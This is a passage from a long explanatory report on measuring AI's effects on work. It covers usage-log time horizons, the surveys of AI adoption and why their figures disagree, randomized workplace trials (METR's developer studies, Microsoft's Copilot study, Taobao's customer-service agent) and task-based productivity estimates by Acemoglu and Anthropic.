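Scientists do seem to choose tasks this way. Anthropic had a language model rate how well AI could do each research task. Scientists used Claude for the fifth of tasks rated highest two to four times as much as you would expect from the time they spend on them, and hardly at all for the lowest fifth, which was mostly physical work. These figures come from *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Relatively little of the use was for generating ideas and collecting data, which scientists in an accompanying survey picked as most important.

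Users also split up long tasks and correct the model's mistakes. Someone who needs a business plan can ask for an outline, fix it, and then go through the sections one at a time. The log then shows one long task that succeeded, though the model only did short pieces of it without help. This probably explains much of the gap between 19 hours in chat and 3.5 hours on the API, where each record is a single request. METR's test measures what a model can do without such help.

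Measured success also depends on the judge. Claude judges each session from the transcript alone, so it can count a plausible but wrong answer as a success. In the Claude Code study, users with at least intermediate knowledge achieved at least partial success in 91% to 92% of sessions, about three times their rate of verified success. Some sessions without hard evidence of success probably succeeded too, so the true rate is likely between the two.

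Errors in the time estimates can lengthen the horizon further. If Claude mistakes some short tasks for long ones and some long tasks for short ones, success appears to fall more slowly with length than it really does, so the fitted line crosses 50% at a longer task. Anthropic reports that METR, one of the three outside groups that used its tool in 2026, compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. Correlated estimates can still be far off for individual tasks.

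The API result is close to METR's, but that agreement is weak evidence for either figure. Users' choice of tasks raises the API success rate, and splitting long jobs into isolated requests may lower it. The 19-hour figure is even less reliable because it comes from extending the fitted line to much longer tasks.

Models' longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from 25 minutes in September 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, according to the newsletter Latent Space. These times aren't directly comparable to METR's five hours for Opus 4.5, which refers to a person's working time.

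### Delegation and what happens after the chat

Usage logs show how people share work with AI, which test scores cannot. In the Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of decisions about how to do it. Researchers at Stanford, another of the outside groups, found that over half of Claude conversations involved handing over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. They had expected people to keep more of that work. Users still set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output before using it.

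Usage logs capture little of the time people spend on such checking. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ChatGPT, for example to ask for a correction, but the logs don't show when a scientist spots an error and fixes it alone. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents write.

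Logs also don't show whether anyone used the result. A programmer may delete the code the next day, or a client may reject the report. METR (2026) had a model estimate how much time AI saved in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff, compared with doing the same tasks without AI. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but METR treats them as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain was much lower.

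A company's usage logs omit tasks that nobody tries with AI and work that people do with a rival product. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their logs and found that people said AI could do more of their work than the logs for their occupations suggested. Heavy users were more likely to be in the survey, which may explain some of the difference.

Some of AI's largest effects may never appear in chat logs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs around AI. Chat logs don't record a company's decision not to replace a departing employee.

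## Adoption surveys: how many people and firms use AI, and how much

Usage logs cover only people who already use AI, so they can't show how many don't. Surveys can, but their results vary widely. In the second half of 2026, estimates of the share of American workers or businesses using AI ranged from 16% to 56%, depending on whom the researchers asked and what they counted as use.

### The figures side by side

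The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. About a quarter of businesses now use AI, including over 60% of those in computing and publishing, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The overall share is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

Surveys of workers give higher figures. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, which tracks US employees, reports that just over half use AI at work at least occasionally. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) gives the latest results from the Real-Time Population Survey of working-age adults, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The Census Bureau also surveys individuals, and CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports the bureau's figure for workers. Ramp,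 a business payments company, counts firms that pay for AI, and TechInformed reports Ramp's July total.

| Survey or count | Period | Population | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey of businesses | Published December 2026 | US businesses, each counting once | Any business function, past two weeks | 25% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | US employees aged 18 and over | At work, a few times a year or more | 53% |
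| Gallup | August 2026 | The same | At work, daily | 16% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | May 2026 | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for their job | 45% |
| Census survey of individuals | Published August 2026 | US workers | AI on the job | About 55% |
| Ramp payment data | July 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's data | Paying for AI models, platforms or tools | 56% |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | The whole world | Any use in a week | 1.2 billion users |
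| Google's Gemini app | October 2026 | The whole world | Any use in a month | Over 1 billion users |

The two company counts include use outside work, such as homework and recipes. Adding them together would count many people twice, and a monthly total includes people who opened the app only once.

### Why the surveys disagree

Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but account for 56% of employment, according to a Federal Reserve staff note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Large firms are also more likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages six rounds of the Census survey up to early October 2026. The table combines these averages with Allen's figures on firm size.

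| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 95% | 26.6% | About 23% |
| 50 to 99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

About 23% of firms use AI, but the figure is 34% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, applied the same weighting to detailed data from around the end of 2025, and the share rose from 18% to 32%.

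Weighting by firm size still leaves a large gap between the surveys. Senior executives' answers to a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey in November 2025 implied that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that used AI. Allen thinks differences in sampling and in the unit each survey counts probably explain most of the disagreement. But weighting raises the Census Bureau's figure only from 18% to 32%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from who answers and how they understand the question. Executives may know more about their firm's AI use than whoever fills in the Census form, and they may also feel pressure to report some. When the Atlanta survey asked specifically about large language models, the figure was 54%.

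Small changes in wording matter too. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed this to "any of its business functions", so a manufacturer that used AI only for marketing could now say yes. Reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Treating the old and new figures as one series would greatly overstate how fast AI spread that winter.

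The survey's wording changed again in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The share of businesses answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers. Among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so the drop in the overall yes share is poor evidence that AI use fell.

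Employees also use AI in ways their employers don't count. Half of workers at small businesses use it at work, according to a survey described in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, while fewer than a quarter of firms with under 50 employees report any use. The survey probably defines small businesses more broadly, but firm size can't explain much of the gap, because even the largest firms in the Census data reach only 41%. About a fifth of the workers said that employees trying tools on their own drove most of the adoption at their workplace. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the disagreement between surveys, because executives report so much AI use. That argument is convincing for large firms whose executives pay attention to AI, but less so for a small firm whose owner has never asked what the staff do with ChatGPT.

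### Payment records

Payment data avoid some of the problems with surveys because they record whether a firm paid an AI company. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) found that 50.4% of the businesses in its data paid for AI in March 2026, compared with a government estimate of 18.9%. Ramp says surveys are often unreliable and disconnected from what businesses actually do.

However, Ramp's customers aren't typical businesses. Appalach AI's *Business AI adoption crossed 50%* breaks down the March figure by source of funding. 80% of companies backed by venture capital paid for AI, compared with 64% of those backed by private equity and 45% of the rest. Even that 45% is more than double the government's estimate, so a surplus of start-ups can't explain the whole gap. Firms that manage their spending with Ramp's software may be quicker to try new software of any kind. A firm also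 counts as an adopter if it has a single subscription, even if nobody uses it.

Payment records miss some use as well. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of graduates of its training program for small-business owners. Among owners who used AI, 54% used features built into software they already had, such as QuickBooks or Microsoft 365. A payment for that software looks like any other office expense, and a surveyed owner may not think of the features as AI. Some 73% used only free tools or spent less than $100 a month.

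Ramp put the share of businesses using AI at 56% in July 2026, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that growth slowed in August. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* was premature in claiming in June that the share was "rapidly approaching 100%", but the case for its other claim, that spending per employee had become the more useful measure, is much stronger. Among firms that pay for AI, the median firm spends $12 per employee a month, while the median for the top 1% is $7,401. If all these firms had the same number of employees, one firm at the higher figure would spend six times as much as 99 firms at the lower one combined. AI companies' revenue therefore depends heavily on how much the biggest users spend, which a count of adopters doesn't capture.

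### From 53% of employees to 6% of working hours

Adoption is the share of people or firms that use AI at all, and intensity is how much of their work it touches. Gallup's figures show a large difference between the two, since fewer than a third of the employees who use AI at work use it daily. The best source for hours of use is again the Real-Time Population Survey. AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

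Suppose 100 typical employees each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in total.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53 |
| Employees who use it a few times a week or more | 32 |
| Employees who use it daily | 16 |
| Hours of work that AI assists | 252 of 4,000 (6.3%) |
| Hours that workers say AI saves | 88 (2.2%) |

The example is only approximate because it combines two surveys with different populations and definitions. But it shows how adoption can be 53% while AI assists in about one working hour in 16. A person still does some of the work during those hours.

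In the Real-Time Population Survey, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week. Assuming these users worked the same hours as other workers, AI assisted about 16% of their work time, or 6.4 hours in a 40-hour week. If every worker used AI that much, it would still assist only about 16% of all work hours. To go much further, people would have to use it for more of their work. Senior executives don't seem to use AI heavily either. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in four countries and found that they used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, although 69% of their firms used AI.

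The time each user spends with AI at work is rising slowly. In the third quarter of 2024, 28.2% of employed adults had used AI for work in the past week, and at about that time it assisted 4.1% of work hours. About three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours since then came from more people using AI each week, and the rest from each user spending more time with it.

Gallup's data show a clearer shift towards regular use. In the third quarter of 2025, 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year, 23% at least a few times a week and 10% daily, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. A year later, total use had grown by 8 points and use at least a few times a week by 9, so all the net growth was among regular users.

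Hours of use are also becoming a worse measure of how much work AI does, because someone who spends five minutes instructing an agent may get back work that would have taken a person all afternoon. A survey of how long people use AI could record those five minutes, while the agent's computing costs would appear in payment data. This may partly explain why spending differs so much more between firms than hours of use seem to differ between workers.

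### Compared with personal computers and the internet

By August 2025, about three years after the launch of ChatGPT, 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. Vistage reports that adoption was far ahead of that of personal computers and the early commercial internet at similar points in their spread. In the survey's 2026 update, the share of adults using generative AI reached 62% in May, so it has kept growing by about 10 points a year. Growth in use at work sped up, from 4 points in the year to August 2025 to almost 8 in the next nine months.

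The comparison counts anyone who uses the technology, so a person who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as a programmer who works with it all day. Early adopters of the personal computer had to buy an expensive machine or have an employer who did, whereas most people could try ChatGPT for free on a phone or computer they already owned. Fast early adoption is partly a result of that low cost, and is weak evidence of how useful people found the technology.

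The lead is also smaller at work. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, which presented the survey's first results, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that AI had spread through workplaces about as fast as the personal computer had. In late 2024, AI assisted only 1% to 5% of work hours. The comparison has no matching figure for early computers, so it doesn't show that AI is changing daily work any faster than they did.

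### Why people don't use AI

In February 2026 Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports the reasons employees gave for rarely or never using AI that their employer had made available. Respondents could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Worry about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
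| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Only the last of these is directly about what AI can do, and it was the least common of the four. An earlier Gallup survey, which asked non-users for their main reason, seems to show the opposite. Kemp's *Manager Support Drives Employee AI Adoption* reports that 44% said AI couldn't help with their work, 16% had no access to AI tools, 11% didn't want to change how they worked, and 10% didn't know how to use AI. The earlier survey included people whose employers offered no AI tools, who may be more likely to have jobs that AI can't help with much. Asking for a single reason also hides secondary concerns such as privacy.

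In both surveys, a large minority of non-users doubted that AI could help them. More capable models might persuade some of them, but it is hard to know how many of those doubts are correct. Some clearly are, because a chatbot can't drive a truck or draw blood. Others may come from people who have never tried AI or who last tried a much weaker model.

Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed nearly 14,000 workers and found that the type of work only partly explains who uses AI. Researchers have scored occupations by how much of their work AI could in principle do, and the best of these scores explain about half the variation in adoption between occupations. The scores predicted that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8% do, probably because they handle private records. Almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about twice the predicted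 share.

The scores are much worse at predicting which individuals use AI. In most occupations, some people use it and others don't, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Experience seems to matter more. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which fits the idea that learning to use it takes effort but then helps with many kinds of work. As with Claude's experienced users, though, some of the difference may arise because people who keep using AI differ from those who stop.

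Employers can also influence how often workers use AI. Where AI is available, 78% of employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are frequent users, compared with 44% of other employees. Some of that difference may arise because managers have more reason to encourage AI in teams where it already works well. In the small-business survey, only about one in ten workers said they had been offered formal training, and 41% said it was unclear how AI applied to their business.

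## Workplace experiments: how much time AI saves

Workers' answers in the Real-Time Population Survey imply that AI saves 2.2% of all working hours, but nobody timed the work. Each worker guessed how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, and experiments show that such guesses can be wrong even about whether AI saved any time.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is also unreliable, because users differ from non-users and pick the tasks that suit AI. Suppose a programmer uses AI for five simple tasks that take an hour each, and does five difficult ones by hand that take three hours each. The tasks done with AI take a third as long even if AI saves no time.

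Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin flip decides who gets AI, or which tasks people may use it for, the two groups differ only by chance. With enough people or tasks, those chance differences average out, and any difference in time is the effect of AI.

### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known experiment found that AI made programmers slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran it for METR and reported the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

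Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. METR then assigned each task at random. On 136 tasks, the developers could use any AI tool or none, and on the other 110 they could not use generative AI. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. The tasks took two hours on average. The trial measured:

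change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. They misjudged the effect of AI rather than time in general, since their forecasts of which tasks would take longest were fairly accurate.

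The confidence interval for the measured change in completion time runs from a 2% increase to a 39% increase. The trial is strong evidence that these developers did not get the 20% speedup they thought they had, but weaker evidence of how much they slowed down.

### Why AI slowed them down

The screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

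Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the models lacked unwritten knowledge that the developers had picked up over the years. The study had only 16 developers, so the evidence for any single cause is tentative.

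Of the developers in the trial, 44% had used Cursor before, and AI slowed them about as much as it slowed the rest. The developers also showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Both results count against the common objection that inexperience with the tools explains the slowdown. The team also found evidence against cheating and outdated models as explanations.

It is less clear why the developers felt faster. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken that for saving time.

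Other trials of AI coding tools found gains. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI. The less experienced developers gained the most. Becker and colleagues are wary of measures that count output, because AI can lead people to write longer code or split a job into smaller pieces without getting more done. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before the random assignment. The results don't necessarily conflict, because few corporate programmers know their code as well as METR's developers knew theirs.

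Becker and colleagues warned against applying their result to other settings or later models. METR estimates that the best model's time horizon grew more than tenfold between early 2025 and early 2026, so the trial is poor evidence of how today's tools affect the same developers.

### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. In results published in February, METR (2026) found that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include a small slowdown.

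METR considers the data unreliable and thinks AI probably helped more than these figures suggest. Many developers would not join a study that made them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction.

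Suppose developers have 100 one-hour tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on 80 of them and 75% on the other 20, for an overall saving of 19%. If the developers keep 15 of the 20 tasks with the larger saving out of an experiment, even a perfectly run experiment on the remaining 85 tasks would find a saving of only 9%.

Random assignment can't correct for this, because the developers choose the tasks before the coin flip. Some also failed to finish tasks after learning they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the long ones, the work without AI looks quicker than it was.

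*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, looked for larger gains within the same data. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These gains are modest, but the analysis could not include the tasks and people missing from the trial.

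### Two fewer hours of email

Microsoft ran a much larger experiment on ordinary office work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) covers 7,137 workers at 66 firms over six months. Microsoft randomly chose which workers received Copilot, an AI assistant built into its programs for email, meetings and documents. About 80% of those workers used it, and in the second half of the experiment these users spent two fewer hours a week on email. They also worked less outside regular hours.

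The effect of offering a tool is smaller than the effect of using it, because some people ignore the offer. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* gives both figures. Email time fell by about 1.4 hours a week, or 12%, among everyone offered Copilot, and by about two hours, or 17%, among those who used it. Researchers can't get the second figure by comparing users with non-users, since that would bring back the problem of self-selection. Instead, they compare everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it, and then calculate:

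effect on users = effect of the offer / share who used the tool because of the offer

Dividing 1.4 by 0.8 gives 1.75 hours, or roughly two. This assumes that the offer had no effect on people who never used Copilot.

The result also depends on who counts as a user. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the offer of Copilot saved 1.3 hours a week and that regular users saved 3.6. The second estimate is probably too high because it attributes all the savings to regular users, including any time saved by occasional users. The 1.3-hour estimate is more relevant to a firm deciding whether to buy Copilot for all its staff, since the firm would also pay for unused licenses.

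The researchers found no clear change in the amount or mix of work people did. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, reports that workers with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as colleagues without it, but somewhat faster. Time in meetings rose significantly at some firms and fell significantly at just as many.

One explanation is that people can change their email habits on their own, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting or reassign a report. The researchers tested this by checking whether people's work changed more when more of their close colleagues had Copilot. They found no such pattern, but the test was weak because even in the half of the sample with more Copilot access among close colleagues, only 37% of those colleagues had it on average.

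Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week. The earlier version of the paper found that regular users gained almost four hours a week of email-free time in blocks of at least half an hour. The experiment doesn't show what they achieved in that time. It also took place during Copilot's early rollout, so it did not test agents that can carry out a whole task.

### An AI agent in customer service

An experiment at Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, tested an agent that dealt with customers directly. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 680,676 chats from August 2024 involving 647 customer service workers. Alibaba randomly gave 302 of the workers an AI agent that could handle standard requests while they supervised and took over when necessary. These workers handled all other chats themselves, and the remaining 345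 had no agent.

Chats became 3.2% shorter overall. In the standard requests that the agent was allowed to handle, they became 16.8% shorter, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers were no more likely to contact the company again about the same problem within a week, so the agent seems to have solved problems about as often as people did.

The agent could handle only about 6% of chats. The other chats became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. The time saved on each of these chats is small, but there are so many of them that, by a rough calculation, they account for more than half of the total time saved. Workers with an agent switched away from customers in these chats less often, probably because they had fewer other chats to handle.

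The effect also depended on whether a worker had to take over from the AI agent. Wang and colleagues took chats that the agent had started and matched them with similar chats that people handled alone.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44% | +19% | No clear change |
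| A worker chose to take over | 12% | +10% | −0.52 |
| Software flagged an unhappy customer | 9% | +41% | −0.93 |

A human had to take over in nearly two-thirds of the agent's chats, and all of those took longer on average than if a person had handled them from the start. When workers took over chats with unhappy customers, they put in less effort, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think the software brought them in too late. However, the coin flip decided only which workers got the agent, not which chats went wrong, so some of the customers in the last row might have been unhappy with a human too.

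### Law, design and robotics

In a trial on legal tasks, AI improved the quality of work as well as its speed. The trial tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, a tool built for lawyers. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that 127 students from two law schools took part. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two assignments without AI and two with each tool, in random combinations. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism.

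Both tools improved quality in four of the six assignments, and the students worked more efficiently on nearly all six. Earlier studies had mostly found that AI made legal work faster but not much better. The assignments were realistic, but the researchers set them, and the students lacked the long familiarity with a client or case that practicing lawyers often have. The developers in METR's study had that kind of familiarity, which is one reason AI helped them so little.

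Experience can also affect which tasks AI speeds up. In the randomized experiment in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), product managers saved time on the simpler design tasks, while professional designers saved time only on the most complex one. AI may help non-specialists with simple work that specialists already do quickly. An average over both groups would hide this difference.

Recent agents don't guarantee a gain either. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers at a company tried agents on real tasks during two focus days. Only one task, which involved highly repetitive code, went at least as well with an agent as without AI on both days. The researchers had expected better results because a language model had managed key steps of the same tasks in cleaner, benchmark-like conditions. They blame the difference in conditions and the developers' inexperience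 with agents. By the second day, the gap in code quality had shrunk, but the code written with agents still worked less well than the code written without AI.

### When several agents work at once

Most of these experiments measure the time a task takes. That works when a person does one task at a time, but many programmers now start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. Some developers in METR's second trial said they no longer knew how much time to report for each task.

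Suppose a developer can finish one task an hour without AI. With AI, the developer starts three agents on three tasks, spends 20 minutes directing and checking each one, and finishes all three tasks after 90 minutes. Two are as valuable as the developer's usual work. The third is a minor improvement worth a quarter as much, which the developer would not have bothered to make by hand.

| Measure | Without AI | With three agents | Apparent effect |
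|---|---|---|---|
| Time from start to finish of a task | 60 minutes | 90 minutes | 50% slower |
| Developer's attention per task | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 67% less time |
| Tasks finished per hour | 1 | 2 | 100% more |
| Value produced per hour, in usual tasks | 1 | 1.5 | 50% more |

All four rows describe the same morning's work. An experiment that times each task from start to finish would show a slowdown, even though the developer produced more.

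In METR's analysis of its own staff's Claude Code transcripts, the person with the largest estimated time savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the other six averaged between about 1 and 1.5. METR concludes that trials in which people do one task at a time may understate what AI can do for them. But the analysis can't show that running more agents caused the savings, and some of the extra tasks were probably worth little. In a sample of eight code changes by one employee, about half of the estimated working time went to things the person would not have done without AI.

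### What to measure instead of time per task

METR now prefers to ask about the value of people's work. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. One question was how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI. The median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI as without it. When METR asked about speed instead, the median answer was 3 times as fast.

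Value is closer to what employers care about, but a survey still measures what people believe. Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look up the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was far from random.

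Counts of output don't depend on anyone's memory, but with AI they grow much more at the early stages of work than at the later ones. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* compares over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers who hadn't adopted the same AI tools. Together, three generations of tools raised the number of code changes by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50%, and a measure still closer to finished software by 30%. The developers chose their own tools, so some of these differences may come from who adopted them.

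The same problem affects estimates based on code alone. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. More code can also make later work harder. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found that development sped up for a while in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, but their code became more complex in the long run.

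A better trial would count the accepted work that a person or team finishes over several weeks, have reviewers grade it without knowing whether AI helped, and track later repairs. Customer service firms can already do something similar with repeat contacts and ratings. To study people who use several agents at once, researchers would have to assign AI to people instead of tasks. This design, which METR has considered, would stop participants from holding back particular tasks. But it would need more people to detect the same effect, and even fewer developers might agree to give up AI completely. METR may therefore run shorter trials at higher pay. In its survey, the median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month.

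## From time saved to company profits and national productivity

American workers say that AI saves them 2.2% of their working hours. That raises national productivity only if the savings are real and people use the extra time to produce something. Economists have studied this by adding up the savings on individual tasks and by looking for AI's effects in company results and national statistics.

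### The task-based formula

To add up savings on tasks, economists usually use a version of Hulten's theorem:

gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labor and capital. If AI cuts costs by 20% on tasks that make up 10% of the economy by value, the same workers and machines can produce about 2% more. The cost saving is usually smaller than the time saving, because wages are only part of a task's cost.

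MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied this formula in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and estimated that AI would raise US TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks, by value, that AI could affect | 20% |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% |
| Share of all tasks affected (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Average saving in labor costs | 27% |
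| Labor's share of the cost of these tasks | 53.5% |
| Average saving in total costs (27% × 53.5%) | 14.4% |
| Gain in TFP (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

The 27% is the average result of two early experiments, one on business writing and one on customer service. Acemoglu expected smaller savings on harder tasks, so he cut his estimate to 0.53%.

Of Acemoglu's assumptions, the share of tasks affected looks the most out of date. The 23% came from a study of image-recognition systems that firms would have to build themselves, whereas a firm can now subscribe to a general-purpose model for a few dollars per employee. AI assisted 6.3% of US work hours in the second quarter of 2026, more than the 4.6% of tasks that Acemoglu expected it to affect by 2034. Hours and value are different measures, but the comparison suggests that AI has spread much faster than he assumed.

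Acemoglu's figure for the saving per task has held up better. If workers saved 88 hours on tasks that took them 252 hours with AI, those tasks would otherwise have taken 340 hours, so the saving was 26%. Taken at face value, a 2.2% saving in hours would already have raised TFP by about 1.2%, nearly twice his ten-year estimate. However, METR's first trial showed that people can believe AI is saving them time when it is slowing them down.

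The formula also leaves out some of the ways AI could raise productivity. The critique *contra acemoglu on ai* argues that AI could double productivity growth just by speeding up research and development, and that Acemoglu dismissed this possibility in a single sentence. The doubling is speculative, but leaving out research now looks like a more serious omission than it did in 2024. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve say in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI already appears to be speeding up research, and cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics as an example.

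### Anthropic's estimates

Anthropic uses the same theorem but estimates much larger time savings. Claude estimates how long each task in the usage logs would take a person alone and how long it takes with AI. By these estimates, AI makes chat tasks that require a high-school education 9 times faster and those that require a college degree 12 times faster. A ninefold speedup saves 89% of the time, compared with Acemoglu's 27%.

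Anthropic calculated from these speedups that widespread use of 2025's models could raise annual US labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for a decade. Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, rises by more than TFP because firms also invest in more equipment as they become more productive. If labor receives 60% of national income, this increase corresponds to about 1.1 points of TFP growth a year, roughly 16 times Acemoglu's estimate.

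In January 2026 Anthropic reduced the estimate to account for tasks that Claude fails. It multiplied the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate, which lowered the gain to 1.2 percentage points a year based on chat and 1.0 based on the API. Even the smaller gain would return US productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s. The correction may be too small, because it assumes that a failed attempt saves no time, when a failure can add work time, as it did at Taobao when workers had to take over chats from the AI agent.

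The results also depend on which tasks Anthropic includes. It counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, and chose this cutoff because doing so reproduced the earlier 1.8-point estimate. Including every task with at least 15 conversations would raise the estimate to about 5 points a year, a larger change than the correction for failed tasks makes.

Other economists using similar methods have also reached very different answers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated in 2024 that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The formula is simple, but nobody knows the correct inputs.

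### Bottleneck tasks

Adding up the savings task by task can also exaggerate the total when a job includes something AI can't do. Suppose a teacher spends 10 hours a week preparing lessons and 30 hours teaching them, and AI speeds up only the preparation. If every lesson needs its own preparation, a week's lessons still take 30 hours to teach:

gain in output = 40 / (30 + 10 / speedup) − 1

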